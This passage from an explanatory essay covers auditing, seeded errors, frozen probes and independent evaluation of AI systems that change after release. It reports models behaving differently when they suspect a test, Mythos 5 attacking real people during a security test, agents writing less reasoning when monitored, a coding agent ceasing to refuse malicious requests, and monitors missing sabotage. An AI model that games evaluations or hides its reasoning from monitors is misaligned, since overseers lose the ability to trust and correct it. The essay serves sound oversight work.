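| Predictions change the outcomes | Withhold predictions for a random group | The prediction doesn't affect that group indirectly |
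| Reviewers remove only the errors they see | Plant errors, and audit random cases with a stronger check | Planted errors are as hard to see as real ones, or the stronger check can recognise the real ones |
| The checker makes the same mistakes | Score the checker on known answers | The answers come from an independent source |
| An organisation accepts warning signs | Compare all past cases with the original standard | Somebody wrote the standard down and kept the records |
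| The system changes after release | Repeat the safety tests on the complete current system | It behaves in tests as it does in use |

If the assumption fails, the test can come out clean with the error still there.

### Random audits

A random audit closely examines cases picked by chance, whether or not anything looks wrong. Most checking starts with an alarm or a complaint, but a hidden error may produce neither.

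Suppose an agent handles 100,000 jobs a month and its monitor flags 1,000 of them. The flagged jobs show how often the monitor raises false alarms, but only a sample of the other 99,000 can show what it misses. If auditors examine 300 of these and find errors in 6, the monitor misses errors in about 2% of unflagged jobs, or roughly 2,000 jobs a month.

An audit that finds nothing is informative too. If a share p of all cases contain an error, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean audit 5% of the time comes from

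(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A 300-case audit is not much help with rare disasters. An agent that deleted a customer's files once in every 1,000 jobs would still pass it 74% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases.

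The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose a company updates its agent every week and audits 30 jobs from each version. If it finds no errors in ten weeks, it has 300 clean cases, so the average error rate over those weeks is probably below 1%. But customers are now using the tenth version, and the company has audited only 30 of that version's jobs. On that evidence alone, the tenth version's error rate could be nearly 10%.

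The most important condition is that auditors recognise an error when they see it. If they notice only one error in five, 300 clean cases limit the true error rate to 5% instead of 1%, and if they notice none, the audit sets no limit. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people supervising a coding agent missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. Auditors who did no better could use 300 clean cases to limit the error rate only to about 2.5%.

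An audit should therefore use a stronger check than everyday review does. Auditors could write new tests for the code, phone the customer, or wait a month to see what happened. This would be impractical for every job, but a company may well manage it for 300.

### Seeded errors

A company can find out how much its reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Suppose it plants 50 errors, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. They caught 80% of the planted errors, so if they also caught 80% of the real ones, the total is

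20 × 50/40 = 25

Five real errors remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and checking what share of a later catch has tags.

Luck affects this estimate a little. With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, which would put the total between 22 and 30. A difference in difficulty matters far more:

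| Share of real errors that reviewers catch | Real errors in total | Real errors still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as with the planted ones | 25 | 5 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |

In all three cases, the reviewers report 40 planted errors and 20 real ones. If earlier reviews have removed the easy errors, the remaining real ones are probably harder to see, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

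Researchers who test AI monitors have the same problem. To estimate how often models cheat in its tests, Britain's AI Security Institute measured its monitor's miss rate on cheating that people had identified by hand, and it still treats its counts of cheating as a lower bound. In another of the institute's studies, one monitor missed less than 1% of planted sabotage in a standard test but up to 23% in a harder one, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

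Seeding is more reliable for measuring change. If reviewers caught 80% of planted errors in January and 60% of equally difficult ones in June, they have become less careful or less able, whatever the true number of errors. Seeding could settle whether the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study had relaxed or the AI-written code had improved, because better code wouldn't make a planted error harder to catch.

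### Frozen probes and archived versions

A frozen probe set is a fixed collection of test cases that a company runs on every version of its system. Because the cases stay the same as the system drifts, they give the company a constant reference for comparing versions. Shao and colleagues used malicious requests in this way and found that their coding agent refused them less often over time.

Using the same cases every time also makes small changes visible. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 probes right, and an updated version gets 892. Eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If the update had really made no difference, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. With a fresh set of 1,000 questions for each version, chance alone would often produce a gap of eight. (Language models can answer the same question differently on different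 runs, so a company would need to run each probe several times.)

The company should compare each version with the first one. A rule that no update may score more than one percentage point below the previous version would allow ten updates like this one in a row, which together would lower the score by eight points.

Probes become outdated when the right answer changes, as it does for a question about this year's tax rates, or, more often, when the agent's work changes. If a company wrote its probes when the agent could only edit files, they won't catch the errors it later makes when sending emails.

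Probes can also leak into training. Published probes can end up in the text that later models learn from, and an agent with a memory can save notes on them. Developers can cause a subtler leak by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best on the probes. The score then holds steady or rises for reasons unrelated to performance on real work, which can hide a decline in that performance.

To check for a leak, the company can write new probes of the same kind and difficulty. If the system gets 92% of the old probes right and 81% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old ones. The company can slow this by keeping some probes secret and using them only rarely, but developers learn a little from every result they see, so even secret probes become less useful over time.

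The company can also use an archived version to tell whether the system got worse or the jobs got harder. Suppose last year's system succeeded at 90% of last year's jobs, and today's system succeeds at 84% of today's. The company can run last year's system on today's jobs. If it also succeeds at 84%, the jobs got harder, but if it succeeds at 90%, today's system is worse.

This requires an archive of the complete system, including its weights, memory, saved skills, tools and instructions. Combining last year's weights with this year's memory would produce a system that nobody ever used. Even with a complete archive, the old version may fail just because a website it depended on has changed.

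### Tests that a model recognises

A capable language model can often detect whether it is being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (December 2026) reported that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation.

In the worst case, this would make most of the evidence uninformative. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5% of real jobs but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of tests. It would misbehave in only 0.2% of test runs and have a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. An agent that behaved the same way in tests and in use would have almost no chance of passing all 300. Only the 12 runs in which the first agent suspected nothing are informative, and 12 clean runs limit the error rate to about 22%. The other 288 are a no-lose investigation like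 Roxanne's, because the agent would have passed them whether or not it misbehaves in real jobs.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such an agent, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and then either decide that it isn't or carry on exactly as before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same whether or not one recognises it. Tests of an aware model can still be trustworthy if it is invariant.

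Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and in 43% of transcripts they linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Something like the second happened in July 2026, when an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also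 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought everything was simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

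If tests before release lose some of their value, evidence from real use becomes more important. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An advantage of randomly auditing finished work is that the agent cannot know during a job whether that job will be audited, because the auditors pick cases only afterwards. The agent might still suspect that any job could be a test, but users would be well served if that suspicion made it behave well on every job.

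Many AI monitors read the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected. For instance, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

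Few alarms could therefore mean that the agent is behaving well, or that it is writing down less of its reasoning. The number of alarms doesn't show which is true, and it could stay flat for years while the monitor missed a growing share of misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, but AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

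### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Providers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any such loops that remain. Such a loop could easily arise in a lender's model that learns only from the loans it approved.

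Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the law. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include the kind of spreading behaviour that Vaid studied.

These duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 72 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too.

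Neither article specifies a random audit or a holdout. A provider could collect a lot of data about complaints and crashes without learning anything about an error that causes neither.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates changes to AI medical devices. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time, but a change outside the plan may need one. Similarly, under EU rules, a system that keeps learning doesn't need reassessment for changes that its provider determined and documented in advance.

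Such plans work well for a scanner that retrains on images from a new hospital, because its maker can predict what will change and test for it. They suit a general-purpose agent less well, because a test plan written in advance can only cover failures that somebody expected, and nobody would have expected the agent to learn to hand out refunds for good ratings.

In March 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published a report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, including checks on whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure. The report describes gaps in current methods but imposes no requirements, so companies still largely decide what to measure.

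### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator doesn't have to accept a company's choice of what to measure, but until recently most evaluators saw very little of what happened inside the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had to work from Anthropic's report alone when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review was published without redactions.

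Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that six METR staff received laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

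Redactions can make an outside assessment hard for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

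OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in the run, and could compare them to see when a problem began.

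Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* clearly states the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks to assess a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

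Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says it doesn't meet that promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme is still a large improvement on reading a company's own report, and assessors who can run their own tests may find errors the company never thought to look for.

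Test results for a changing system can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole, but the public may then read about a version that no longer exists. Repeating the same tests on later versions would help. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

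Embedded evaluators can adapt too. After months beside a company's engineers, they may come to accept the warning signs that the engineers accept, as reviewers at NASA did. Replacing some of the team each year would bring in people who haven't got used to those signs, though they would need time to learn how the company works.

### Should a company monitor change or limit it?

After each change to a system, monitoring takes time to establish the new version's error rate. A company that audits 30 jobs a week needs ten weeks to show that one version's error rate is below 1%. If it wants that assurance for every version, it can update about five times a year. To update every week, it must audit ten times as many jobs or settle for showing that each version's error rate is below 10%.

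The simplest alternative is to freeze the system between full tests, so that people use the version somebody tested. The main advantage is that nobody has to recognise the new error. Shao and colleagues' coding agent could not have learned to stop refusing malicious requests if its developers had prevented it from storing strategies.

But freezing a system has drawbacks. A frozen system keeps the errors it already has, including any that the last test missed. Its surroundings still change, so a fraud detector frozen in January will encounter new kinds of fraud by June. An agent with fixed weights and no memory can still copy a cheat from a teammate's work. And sometimes a company needs to make a change quickly, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering people.

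A company can get some of the benefits of both a learning system and a fixed one by letting a copy learn while customers use a fixed version. Every few weeks, the company tests the copy, compares it with the last fully tested version and releases it if it passes. This delays improvements, and a strict test will also reject some good ones, as the safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* did.

Limiting the size of each update is less reliable, because a little learning can change behaviour a lot. A company that tested Shao and colleagues' customer service agent every 50 rounds could have approved it just before it collapsed. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

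How strictly a company controls a system's learning should depend mostly on whether it can undo the damage from a mistake. A video platform can let its recommendation system learn continuously, audit it at random and restore an earlier version if something looks wrong. An agent that can make payments or change prescriptions should learn only between tests, because restoring last month's version won't bring back the money or reverse an overdose. It should also be unable to change its own permissions or delete its logs. Those restrictions can limit the damage from an error that no test has found, and the logs give investigators a record to start from.
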